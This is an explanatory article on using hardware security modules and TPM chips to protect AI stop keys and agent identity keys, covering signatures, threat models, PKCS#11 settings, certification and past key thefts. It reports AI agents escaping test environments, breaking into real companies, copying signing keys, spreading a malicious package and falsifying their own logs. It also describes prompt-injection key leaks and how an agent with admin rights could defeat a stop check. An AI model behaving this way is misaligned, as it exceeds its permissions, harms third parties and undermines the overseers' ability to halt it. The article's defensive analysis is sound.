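# Hardware security modules and TPM chips as roots of trust for AI kill-switch keys and agent identity keys

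## Stop keys, agent identity keys and the hardware that holds them

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates cryptographic keys and signs with them without releasing them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security component inside a computer. It also holds keys and can report what software the computer has booted. Banks and certificate authorities have long used HSMs. TPMs are far more common. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, counts over two billion devices that contain one.

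Hardware security modules and TPM chips can both protect two kinds of private key that matter for controlling AI systems. A stop key, or kill-switch key, is one whose signature can halt an AI system or withhold its permission to run. An AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision) uses an agent identity key to prove to other services which agent it is. Someone who steals a stop key can shut down other people's machines or, in some designs, keep a dangerous system running, while someone who steals an agent identity key can impersonate that agent.

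Agents now do work that needs such keys. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026), a study from a Huawei security laboratory, describes agents that sign software changes and certify documents for their operators. In July 2026 an OpenAI model, acting on its own, escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The model used stolen credentials in the attack, according to the legal site FindLaw. That same week two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to require large AI companies to have kill switches. By mid-September a senator was about to introduce another, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

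Most so-called kill switches contain no signing key. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, calls for a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down, but sets no rule on keys or signatures. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists interventions that range from blocking one network address to disconnecting a whole data centre. The trade publication TechTarget describes more modest controls in the products businesses buy, such as a dashboard button, a pause for a single session, and automatic cut-offs for agents that spend too much. It also describes a "hard stop" that revokes the agent's credentials, including its cryptographic keys, so a kill switch can disable an agent identity key.

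A signed order is useful when the machine that must stop is far from the person giving the order, or belongs to someone else, and cannot otherwise tell a real order from a forged one. A dashboard button only shifts this problem to the administrator's login, which someone can also steal.

### How a server checks an order to halt agent 17

Suppose a server running agent 17 receives the message "halt agent 17" over the network. The sender could be the operator's safety office, a competitor or another agent. The server must obey some halt messages for the kill switch to work, but if it obeys all of them, anyone who can reach it can shut the agent down.

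A shared password would be the simplest way to authenticate stop commands, but every server that checks the password must hold it or something derived from it. If the servers store the password itself, an attacker who breaks into one learns how to halt all the others.

A key pair avoids this. It consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the safety office keeps to itself and a public key that it can give to every server. The office uses the private key to make signatures, which servers check with the public key. The public key can't make signatures, so a burglar who copies it from a server can't use it to forge them.

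To sign the order, the safety office's software first runs the text through a hash function, which condenses any message into a short number that changes if even one character of the message does. It then combines that number with the private key to produce the digital signature. In a toy example of RSA, a standard signing method, the public key is the pair *n* = 3233 and *e* = 17, the private key is *d* = 2753, and the order hashes to *h* = 2790.

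- The safety office computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n* = 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65, and sends 65 along with the order. ("Mod" means the remainder after division.)
- The server computes *s*^*e* mod *n* = 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790. It hashes the order it received, gets 2790 as well, and accepts.

If someone on the network changes the 17 in the order to 18, the hash changes and the two numbers no longer match. To sign a new order, a forger needs *d*, and the known way to get it is to split *n* into its prime factors. Here those are 61 and 53, which anyone can find with a pocket calculator. In RSA-2048, a common real size, *n* has 617 digits. (Real systems also pad the hash before they sign it.)

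A valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody changed it afterwards, according to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, as Chen, Moody and colleagues note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). This evidence could settle an argument about who ordered a costly shutdown. Strictly, though, the signature proves only that someone used the private key, so an order that a thief signs with a copied key passes the same checks.

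The server still needs proof that the public key belongs to the safety office. A certificate provides it. This is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, usually with an expiry date and sometimes with a list of permitted uses. A certificate authority signs it, and the server's owner installed that authority's public key at the start. In the example, the certificate might state that the key belongs to the safety office, is valid until 31 December, and may sign stop orders. The server now checks two signatures, one on the certificate and one on the order. Hardware makers issue certificates too. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a device with a built-in key pair and a certificate from its vendor, which let an outside party check that the device is genuine.

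An eavesdropper who recorded a genuine halt order in March can resend it in June, long after the safety office let agent 17 restart, and the signature will still be valid. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The server sends the safety office a fresh random number, the office includes it in the order before signing, and the server refuses any order that carries an old number or none. This requires a round trip over the network. Where that is impractical, the office can number its orders in increasing order, and the server can reject any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. Sambrook and Sovio use a similar rising number to prevent the replay of signing requests that their system has already approved.

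### A rare key and a busy key

Stop keys and agent identity keys rely on the same mathematics but differ in how many machines they affect and how often they are used. A stop key may control thousands of machines and go unused for months. An agent identity key identifies a single agent and may be used to sign thousands of times a day as that agent calls services.

Stop keys and agent identity keys need different custody. If an agent identity key leaks or stops working, the operator can revoke it and issue another, and the harm is limited to what that agent was allowed to do. A leaked stop key puts every machine that trusts it at risk, and a lost one may leave the operator unable to stop anything. A stop key therefore justifies backups, a locked room, and a quorum, meaning that several key holders, say three of five, must act together before the key can sign. An agent working overnight cannot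 wait for three people to approve each request, so its key has to be available to software with nobody present.

Signing speed matters more for agent identity keys than for stop keys. Sambrook and Sovio timed a separate TPM chip at about 341 milliseconds per RSA-2048 signature, against about 1 millisecond in software. A third of a second is trivial for a stop order, because people need far longer to decide on one. It is also tolerable for a single agent, since 5,000 signatures a day would keep the chip busy for less than half an hour. The delay becomes a problem when many agents share a chip. When 20 agents signed through the same chip at once, the average wait rose to 31 seconds and 67 of 100 calls failed. Nearly all the failures occurred because each agent's session had a 300-second time limit, which ran out while requests queued. A longer limit would have prevented some of these failures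 but would not have shortened the queue.

HSMs in data centres sign much faster than TPM chips. Microsoft rates one instance of its Azure Cloud HSM at 1,100 RSA-2048 signatures a second, and possibly three times that when all its parts are available. Amazon's AWS reports about 2,000 a second for a cluster of two HSMs. A fleet of 1,000 agents that each sign 5,000 times a day needs 58 signatures a second on average, while one TPM chip manages three. The operator can either send all the signing to a data-centre HSM or let each machine's TPM sign for the few agents that run there.

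Small HSMs can be slow, however. Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Device Specifications* lists about 139 milliseconds per RSA-2048 signature, or roughly seven signatures a second. That is slow for a fleet of agents, but it is enough for most stop keys. The exception is a stop key that signs permits to run that expire unless someone renews them. Such a key has to sign regularly, so it is harder to keep in a safe.

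### Why a key should never leave its hardware

A private key is data, so if it is stored in a file, any program with permission to read the file can copy it. The original keeps working, and nothing in later signatures identifies which copy made them, so the owner may learn of the theft only from its consequences.

Moving the key out of the file gives only limited protection. Sambrook and Sovio sort current ways of storing agents' keys into three levels: plain files and settings, software vaults that hand over the key when a program needs it, and isolated containers that receive the key at run time and never write it to disk. In all three, the raw key is in ordinary memory at some point, where a sufficiently privileged program can read it.

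Agents make this weakness worse because they read text from strangers, and some follow instructions hidden in it (prompt injection). According to Sambrook and Sovio, in early 2026 the agent framework OpenClaw leaked private keys in under five minutes in response to a single email. In their own experiment, they planted text telling an agent to read out a private key file. Agents leaked the key in 8 of 36 trials (22.2%) across three models. One model leaked it in 6 of 12 trials and another in none. The researchers had told all the models to follow every instruction they encountered, so the 22.2% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

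The figure fell to zero when the key was behind an HSM interface. This would hold for any model, however easy to trick, because there was no longer a key file to read. The main trials used a software emulator of an HSM, so they support the claim about files but don't show how well a real chip resists direct attack.

The private key is non-exportable. The device generates it internally and offers no command that returns it in readable form. A program on the host computer receives only a handle, a reference number it uses to ask the device to sign data. The device then returns the signature. An intruder who takes over the host can request signatures for as long as the access lasts, but cannot copy the key to use elsewhere or later. A key created elsewhere and then imported has weaker protection, because an earlier copy may survive outside the device.

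Hardware that prevents keys from being exported does not check why a signature is requested, so it will still sign if hidden text causes an agent to request one through the proper channel.

### Five places to keep a key

NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines an HSM as a physical device that is protected against intrusion and shows visible signs of tampering. The Trusted Computing Group uses "TPM" more loosely, for separate chips designed to resist tampering, circuits inside a chip that also does other work, protected code on the main processor, and pure software. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a whole program or virtual machine from the rest of the host, so it can protect an agent as well as its key.

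| Hardware | Location | Typical user | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Separate device on a network, in a card slot or on a USB port; also rented from cloud providers | Certificate authorities, banks, software publishers | Keys and signing, from every computer that sends requests |
| Separate TPM chip | Its own chip inside the computer | Owners of business PCs and servers; makers of cars | Keys and boot records, from the main processor and all its software |
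| Firmware TPM | Protected code inside the main processor | Owners of ordinary PCs and laptops | Keys and boot records, from the operating system and other programs |
| Virtual TPM | Software that a cloud host runs for each virtual machine | Cloud customers | Keys and boot records, from software inside the virtual machine |
| Trusted execution environment | A protected mode of the main processor | Cloud customers with sensitive data or AI models | A program or virtual machine and its memory, from the host's operating system |

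Every kind of isolation in the last column has a limit. According to Wikipedia's article *Trusted Platform Module*, a virtual TPM depends on the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a shared computer. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore undermine the virtual TPM. Trusted execution environments exclude the host's operating system, but the Trusted Computing Group warns that a malicious host can still infer some of what happens inside from side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing.

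The server that received "halt agent 17" relied on a signature, then on a certificate, then on the certificate authority's public key, and finally on the component that stores that public key and runs the check. Every arrangement ends in a component like this, which users must assume works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. Engineers call it a root of trust. With an HSM, users must trust the device and its manufacturer. With a firmware TPM, they must also trust the main processor and the code that protects one part of it from another, and with a virtual TPM, they must also trust the cloud provider. An AI company that wants a stop key its cloud provider cannot use or copy should not keep that key in a virtual TPM on the provider's machines.

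## The attackers that hardware keys are meant to resist

Whether a cloud provider counts as an attacker depends on the threat model, which states which attackers a security design should withstand and which it leaves out. Without a threat model, "the key is in an HSM" means little, because the same HSM can stop a thief yet offer no protection against someone who cuts a network cable.

### What an attacker might want

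Copying a key gives an attacker the most lasting power, because the copy works from anywhere until the machines and services that trust the key are updated to reject it. Some stop keys sign permits to run, which lapse unless someone renews them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes stop checks inside AI chips, Petrie (2025) warns that a thief with the authorising key could issue unlimited valid permits. An attacker who copies an agent's identity key can impersonate the agent. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI reports that its agents forged an access token from signing material they had taken from Hugging Face, then used it to download a private file from a user's account.

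An attacker can also use a key without copying it, by getting the device to sign something, either directly or through the program that sends it requests. With an agent identity key, most of the harm ends when the attacker loses access. Brief access to a stop key can do more damage, because one false stop order could halt a whole fleet, and a permit signed during a minute of access might be valid for days.

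In late June, OpenAI's agents sent a forged administrator token to a server that supplied software packages inside OpenAI's own network. The server returned one with a valid signature, so the agents had used its signing key without seeing it. On 13 July they copied the key. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material that the earlier agents had left behind and made themselves administrators again. If the server had kept its key in an HSM, the agents could not have copied it. The June attack would still have worked, because the server itself requested that signature.

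Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about a key or about the software a machine has loaded. With forged attestation, an owner who had removed a machine's stop check could make the machine appear intact and keep receiving permits. An attacker could also pass off a rigged server as an approved one and receive the stop key. Forged attestation could also make an agent identity key stored in an ordinary file appear to be held in hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that services grant permissions partly according to how well hardware protects an agent's key, so under that scheme the forger would gain extra authority.

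An attacker can block a stop command without any key by cutting the connection, discarding the message or disabling the program that reads it. According to Petrie, an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Expiring permits solve this problem because the machines stop unless their permits are renewed, but they also let anyone who can cut the connection for long enough shut the machines down. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. The equivalent attack on an agent identity key is to block news of its revocation, so that services continue to accept an agent whose operator has disowned it.

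Destroying the stop key leaves the operator unable to halt machines that wait for a stop order. If the machines instead need permits to run, they all stop when the last permits lapse, and they stay off unless the operator has a backup key. Destroying an agent identity key only interrupts one agent until its operator issues a replacement.

### Attackers by their access

An attacker without an account on an agent's machine can plant text for the agent to read, for example in an email or a web page. Sambrook and Sovio also consider text in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how the tool works. An attacker who controls the server that offers the tool can write this description. If the planted text misleads the agent, the attacker can use a hardware-held key through the agent but cannot copy the key.

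Malicious code on the same machine often arrives inside a software package. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious versions of the Nx package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan judges that keys held in hardware would have blocked the theft. But the code could still use the hardware to produce signatures. A password on the key helps only if the code can't find the password, and programs that run unattended usually store it nearby.

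An administrator, or an intruder who controls the kernel (the core of the operating system), can read other programs' memory, impersonate the program that normally requests signatures, and discard stop orders as they arrive. The private key still stays inside the device. If the key is in an HSM that requires a quorum of approvers, the attacker also lacks the other approvals. A TPM's boot records help less because they cover what the computer loaded at start-up and may contain no trace of a later break-in.

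HSM makers plan for attackers who have the device in hand and can unplug it, steal it, or open it and probe the circuits. *Hardware assessment in EN 419221-5 (HSM PP)* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, links the European physical-protection requirements for one class of HSM to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Separate TPM chips have some tamper resistance, but they sit in ordinary computers that people lose and resell.

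An insider among the key holders already has some of the authority an outsider would have to steal. Requiring three of five holders to sign stops one dishonest holder from acting alone, but not three who collude. Insiders can also block a stop command by refusing to sign it. DW pointed out that even the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would rely on the cooperation of AI companies.

The manufacturer can build in a weakness or certify a fake device as genuine. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the final chip design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. A cloud provider has less power over a customer's HSM. The HSM's design should prevent the provider from reading the keys, but the provider can always disconnect the device.

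A state may be able to do all of this at once. Petrie notes that it may help design and make chips, know of secret weaknesses in cryptography, and already own the tools for physical attacks. It may also be able to compel a company or a key holder to cooperate.

The table shows which attacks the designers of HSMs and separate TPM chips set out to prevent. "In part" means protection depends on a condition, such as a password the attacker lacks, a quorum, or an honest manufacturer.

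| Attacker | Copy the key | Use it without copying | Forge evidence about a machine | Block a stop | Destroy the stop key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants text | Both | Neither | Both | Neither | In part |
| Malicious code on the same machine | Both | In part | Both | Neither | In part |
| Administrator or kernel-level intruder | Both | In part | In part | Neither | In part |
| Person with the device in hand | HSM; TPM in part | In part | In part | Neither | Neither |
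| Insider among the key holders | Both | In part | Both | Neither | In part |
| Manufacturer or cloud provider | In part | In part | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| State | In part | In part | In part | Neither | Neither |

The column for blocking a stop reads "Neither" throughout because a key device can sign a stop order but cannot deliver it. Key devices also offer little protection against the destruction of keys. They can limit who may delete a key, but a backup stored elsewhere is the only defence against someone physically destroying the device.

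### The agent as an attacker

An AI agent can move between rows of this table. It may start as the victim of planted text, already allowed to request signatures. If it then writes and runs programs to get around a restriction, it becomes malicious code on its own machine, and a flaw in the operating system could give it administrator rights.

Ganesan treats the agent and every program it starts as untrusted. So do Sambrook and Sovio, who consider an agent that follows planted instructions, one that invents actions nobody requested, and one whose host has forged the details of its session. In both papers, the danger comes mainly from the agent's mistakes or from outsiders who steer it.

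Tests in 2026 showed that agents can also break into systems on their own initiative while pursuing an assigned task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

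The techniques were mostly simple. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account of three of the incidents, mentions weak passwords and interfaces that required no login, and reports that the models exploited no complex vulnerabilities. The models' persistence was more striking. Runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and one model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, so it looked for a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find money to pay for the number, then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

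This is more than enough skill to steal keys stored in files. It is weak evidence about HSMs and TPMs, because the models took credentials that software could read, and extracting a key from one of these devices would require a flaw in the device or physical access to it. OpenAI's agents went further than Claude. They found previously unknown software flaws, gained full administrator rights on a machine underneath their test environment, and took administrative control of a cluster of machines. The signing keys they copied were also accessible to software. Agents have therefore reached the administrator's row of the table, but none defeated a key chip in these incidents.

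The incidents provide less evidence about intent. Anthropic found that its models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal what they were doing. In July it had largely accepted the models' claims that they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that judgment in September. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

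None of this tests whether a model would attack a stop key to avoid a shutdown. The models had instructions to break into something, nobody sent them a stop order, and in some cases they tried to end the task themselves. But even an agent with no wish to survive could threaten a key, because a reckless agent might treat a key or a stop check as an obstacle to finishing its task. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the setting was simulated.

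Anthropic's finding on concealment does not hold for every model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. A log that an agent can edit is therefore poor evidence of what its machine has done.

### Whom three designs leave out

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a background program that holds an agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. Its threat model includes planted text, malicious code with an ordinary user's rights, hostile servers and tampered cloud software. It excludes anyone with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine, physical attacks on the hardware, a compromised company login service, and a human who knowingly approves something harmful. Sambrook and Sovio also exclude a compromised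 kernel and physical attacks on the HSM, along with attacks that infer secrets from the timing of its operations.

Petrie assumes much stronger opponents. His main one is a covert non-state project with around a billion dollars and expert hardware engineers, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. In his more ambitious case, a state openly attacks chips it possesses. Resisting a billion-dollar attacker is a design target, since nobody has built the chip and tested it against one.

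The gap makes sense because the machines' owners have different goals. A developer who puts an agent's key in a TPM wants the protection to work, while the owner of a smuggled AI chip wants to defeat it and has physical access to the chip. A capable agent complicates this distinction because it can use a developer's own machine against the developer without any physical access.

If an agent under Ganesan's design gained administrator rights on the laptop where it runs, it could obtain signatures that services would accept as genuine. The authenticator is meant to sign only for programs that it launched, but Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator can defeat this check because it is ordinary software. The agent still could not copy the key. The only other protection would come from two limits outside the laptop. Services check each request against a human-signed list of permitted actions,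 and high-risk actions require fresh approval, which the human can give from a phone.

Sambrook and Sovio also put their checks in software on the host, between the agent and the key device. They warn that ordinary developer tools that access the device directly bypass the checks, so those tools must use a separate key. An agent that controlled the kernel could probably access the device directly too, and the device would sign with the protected key.

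A stop key is in a worse position, because an agent with administrator rights on the machine that checks stop orders can delete the checking program or replace the public key that the program trusts. Orders signed with the private key will then have no effect, even if the key is safe in an HSM in another building. The check has to run somewhere the agent's administrator rights do not reach, such as a separate controller that can cut the machine's power, or the AI chip itself.

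## How a hardware security module guards a signing key

The HSM in that other building has a narrower job than the stop check. It creates the safety office's stop key, signs halt orders with it and prevents anyone from copying the key. With different settings, it can also create an agent identity key, sign with it and keep it from being copied.

### From random numbers to a signature

The safety office first tells the HSM to generate a key pair. For RSA, the device uses an internal source of physical noise to pick two large primes, the counterparts of 61 and 53 in the toy example. It derives the private key from them and returns only the public key. An attacker who can guess part of the random input may be able to work out the private key. 808bits' practitioner essay *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes how the government-certified version of the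 YubiKey, a small security key, was weaker than the consumer model. The self-tests required for certification left predictable data in the memory that supplied the first random numbers after start-up.

Some HSMs hold the private key in internal memory. Others store it on the host computer's disk, encrypted under a master key that never leaves the HSM, and decrypt it only inside the HSM. Entrust's nShield HSMs also let the owner tie a key to a set of smart cards, so a thief with the disk would also need the HSM and the cards.

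The safety office's software reaches the HSM through PKCS#11, a common programming interface that lets one program work with devices from many makers. The standards body OASIS maintains it. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023) is a full standard, and a version 3.2 followed as a committee specification in November 2025. To sign "halt agent 17", the software goes through four steps:

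1. It opens a session with the HSM and logs in, usually with a PIN.
2. It looks up the stop key by name and receives a handle, which, as Sambrook and Sovio note, means nothing outside that session.
3. It sends the handle and the hash of the order, which was 2790 in the toy example.
4. The HSM checks that the session has logged in and that the key's settings allow signing. It computes the signature internally and returns 65. The private key, 2753, stays inside.

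In this arrangement the HSM receives only a hash of the command, so it cannot check whether it is signing "halt agent 17" or "halt every agent". The software that prepares the hash must ensure that the command is correct.

### The settings that keep a key inside

PKCS#11, the *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, gives every key a list of attributes, which are settings that control what the device will do with the key. The standard forbids a device to reveal a private key marked sensitive or non-extractable. A sensitive key can still leave the device if the HSM first encrypts it under another key, which is called wrapping, but a non-extractable key cannot leave even that way. Once a program has set either mark, nobody can remove it.

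| Attribute | Effect | Stop key | Agent identity key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The device never reveals the key in readable form | Yes | Yes |
| Non-extractable | PKCS#11 commands cannot wrap the key for export | Yes, if the maker offers another way to back it up | Yes |
| Wrap with trusted | Only a wrapping key that an administrator has marked as trusted can export the key | Yes, if the key has to be extractable | Rarely needed |
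| Always authenticate | The user must enter the PIN for each use | Yes, unless the key signs permits automatically | No, because the agent's software would have to store the PIN |

Two further attributes record whether a key has always been sensitive and whether it has never been extractable. The HSM sets both itself, and both are false for an imported key, so an auditor can tell an imported key from one that the HSM generated.

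These protections apply only if someone chooses them. "Wrap with trusted" is off by default in both the standard and Alibaba Cloud's HSM service. Makers also implement the attributes differently. Entrust translates them into its own access rules, and Alibaba Cloud documents that its setting against deletion departs from the standard. A buyer therefore has to read the maker's manual as well as the standard.

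### Backup, replacement and destruction

A stop key needs a backup, but marking it non-extractable blocks the ordinary export command. HSM makers therefore provide backup functions outside PKCS#11. Typically, the HSM encrypts its keys under a master key that it shares only with the owner's other HSMs, so a second device can restore them. The owner may split the master key into shares on several smart cards, so that a quorum of card holders must be present.

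A backup of the stop key needs the same protection as the original. A spare HSM in a second locked building gives a thief another target, but he would still have to defeat an HSM. If the encrypted backup and enough smart cards to decrypt it are kept in one drawer, a burglar can load the key into his own device. An agent identity key is easy to replace, so it rarely justifies this effort.

Rotating a key, which means replacing it with a new one, limits how long a stolen copy remains useful. The HSM generates a new pair, the operator distributes the new public key, and for a while machines accept signatures from either key. The operator then configures them to reject the old one, a step that is easy to neglect because everything works without it. If the operator of a stop key destroys the old private key before every machine has the new public key, the machines that missed the update will reject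 every later halt order.

An HSM destroys a key by overwriting it, but the owner must also destroy every backup. A stolen copy will keep working until machines reject the old public key.

### What a FIPS certificate covers

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for hardware and software that handles cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each product against the standard, and a joint US and Canadian authority reviews their reports (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual*, 2025). The standard has four levels. This table draws on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019).

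| Level | Physical protection | Operator login | Keys entered or removed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None required | May be readable |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | By role or by individual | May be readable |
| 3 | Strong case or coating; the device reacts when someone opens a cover or door | By individual | Encrypted, split into parts or sent over a trusted channel |
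| 4 | A tamper-detecting envelope around the device; defences against abnormal voltage and temperature and against deliberately induced faults | By individual, with more than one factor | As at level 3 |

HSMs at levels 3 and 4 respond to tampering by erasing their keys. Someone who forces open a level 3 HSM should therefore find no keys to copy. But forcing it open also destroys the stop key in that device, which helps an attacker who only wants to prevent a halt.

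The phrase "FIPS 140-3 validated" is of little use without the level. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists a level 1 certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, which is software only. The certificate marks physical security as not applicable and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module.

Even at a high certification level, the certificate covers only one firmware version in one configuration, according to 808bits. It does not cover the program that sends requests, the rules on who may log in, the people who hold the operator cards or the procedure that created the first keys. A sales engineer at a large HSM maker told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy certified HSMs switch off the certified mode. That is one person's estimate, but anyone can ask which mode a particular device runs in.

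Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, ceased to be active on 21 September 2026, when they moved to a historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The change did not make the devices weaker, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* still supports buying and using them for existing systems. US agencies that build new systems should choose FIPS 140-3 products, but the validation queue is long. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, counted 285 products under review and 234 in laboratory testing. Requiring signatures designed to resist quantum computers narrows the choice further. Hurst (2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*) found ML-DSA, a new method for such signatures, in only 14 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records, six of them for HSMs.

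### Who can give orders to a cloud HSM

Cloud providers rent out HSMs in two main ways. With a dedicated service such as AWS CloudHSM, the customer creates the device's users and holds their passwords. Amazon keeps an account on the device for synchronisation and encrypted backups, but that account cannot sign with the customer's keys. With a managed service such as Google's Cloud Key Management Service, the customer never logs in to the HSM. Google's software checks each request against an access policy the customer wrote, then passes it to the device.

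*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) uses the managed service to give each agent its own signing key. In its example, a customer-support agent issues refunds. The agent runs under its own service account (a login for software), and the access policy lets that account sign with one HSM-backed key. The agent hashes each refund record and has the HSM sign the hash. The database checks the signature before storing the record. If an intruder later changes a refund from $149 to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit program raises an alarm.

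Separate keys let the operator trace each record to one agent's account and cut off that agent without disturbing the others. They don't help when a customer tricks the agent into requesting a $10,000 refund, because the HSM will sign the request's hash like any other. Saboo and Dong leave this case to a separate filter that checks the amount. Their public demonstration replaces the HSM with a secret shared by the signing and checking programs, so it shows how the database check works but doesn't test the hardware protection.

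In the managed service, the access policy controls who can use the key. An administrator who can edit the policy, or anyone who steals that administrator's login, can add any account, including their own, and obtain valid signatures without touching the HSM. This risk may be acceptable for a refund agent. But a stop key in the same service would be only as safe as the least careful person who can edit its policy, so the operator should let very few people edit it, none of whom manage the agents.

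### How HSMs have failed

Some attacks use only commands that the HSM permits. Jolyon Clulow's *On the Security of PKCS#11* (2003) showed how two commands that are harmless on their own can together release a key. Suppose an HSM holds a key that may both wrap (encrypt) other keys and decrypt data. An attacker with a logged-in session has the HSM wrap a valuable key, then submits the encrypted copy as ordinary data for decryption. The HSM returns the valuable key in readable form because no rule covers this combination of commands. An older 2.x edition of the PKCS#11 standard let a logged-in user perform any operation that the device supported.

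The fix is to stop any one key from having both powers, restrict wrapping to trusted keys and mark signing keys non-extractable. Manufacturers were slow to apply it. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues built a tool that searched for such combinations automatically and ran it on 17 commercial security tokens, which are small relatives of HSMs. Nine were vulnerable, and some of those revealed keys marked sensitive when a program requested them directly. The tool found no attack on the other eight, largely because they offered so few functions.

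An attack on the HSM's firmware does not depend on these settings. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger Donjon, the security team at the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, presented an attack on an HSM model common in banks and large cloud providers. They found memory-handling errors in the code that processes PKCS#11 commands, which let anyone who could send commands to the device, even without logging in, take control of it and extract every key and administrator password. A second flaw, in the check on firmware signatures, let them install altered firmware that survived later updates. The manufacturer, which they did not name, issued fixes.

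An intruder on the host can use an HSM's keys, and this result shows that the intruder can also copy them if the firmware has such a flaw. Owners can reduce the risk by limiting which computers can reach the HSM and by installing updates promptly. However, an update can move the device to a version its certificate doesn't cover, which tempts some owners to wait.

More recent disclosures concern the parts around the cryptographic core. In December 2025 the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws, added a series of entries on Entrust's nShield network HSMs. According to them, a person with physical access could remove the tamper label and screws without leaving evidence and reach the board that manages the chassis. The entries describe control over the appliance but do not report that anyone read keys from the cryptographic module inside it. For the owner of a stop key, an intact label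 is therefore poor evidence that nobody has opened the box.

In 2026 researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in U-Boot, a widely used program that starts devices and can check their firmware's signature. The signature mathematics was sound, and the flaws were in the code that decided which bytes to check. Ryan Hurst, who advises Binarly, points out in his Unmitigated Risk essay *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* that several FIPS-validated products contain a version of U-Boot. Nobody has shown that an HSM is affected. Customers can hardly check this themselves, because makers rarely release HSM firmware and often encrypt it, and the certification record does not show which fixes a maker has applied. Hurst suggests that buyers ask the maker whether anyone has analysed the firmware it shipped.

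### The Microsoft signing key stolen in 2023

In the best-documented theft of an identity-signing key, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US investigators link to China, read email in Microsoft's cloud in May and June 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, described the intrusion in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had a copy of a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A token is a signed statement that its bearer has logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens, so it needed no passwords.

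The intruders entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own access logs and alerted Microsoft.

Two other failures, which an HSM would not have corrected, made the stolen key far more powerful. Microsoft should have retired the key in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing its consumer keys that year after a manual replacement caused a large outage. A flaw in Microsoft's software also let business and government email accept tokens signed with a key meant for consumer accounts.

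It is unclear whether an HSM would have prevented the theft, because nobody has established how the group obtained the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, but acknowledged in March 2024 that it had found no dump containing the key. If the key leaked from ordinary memory, an HSM would have blocked that route, and the group would have needed continuing access to Microsoft's signing system to make more tokens.

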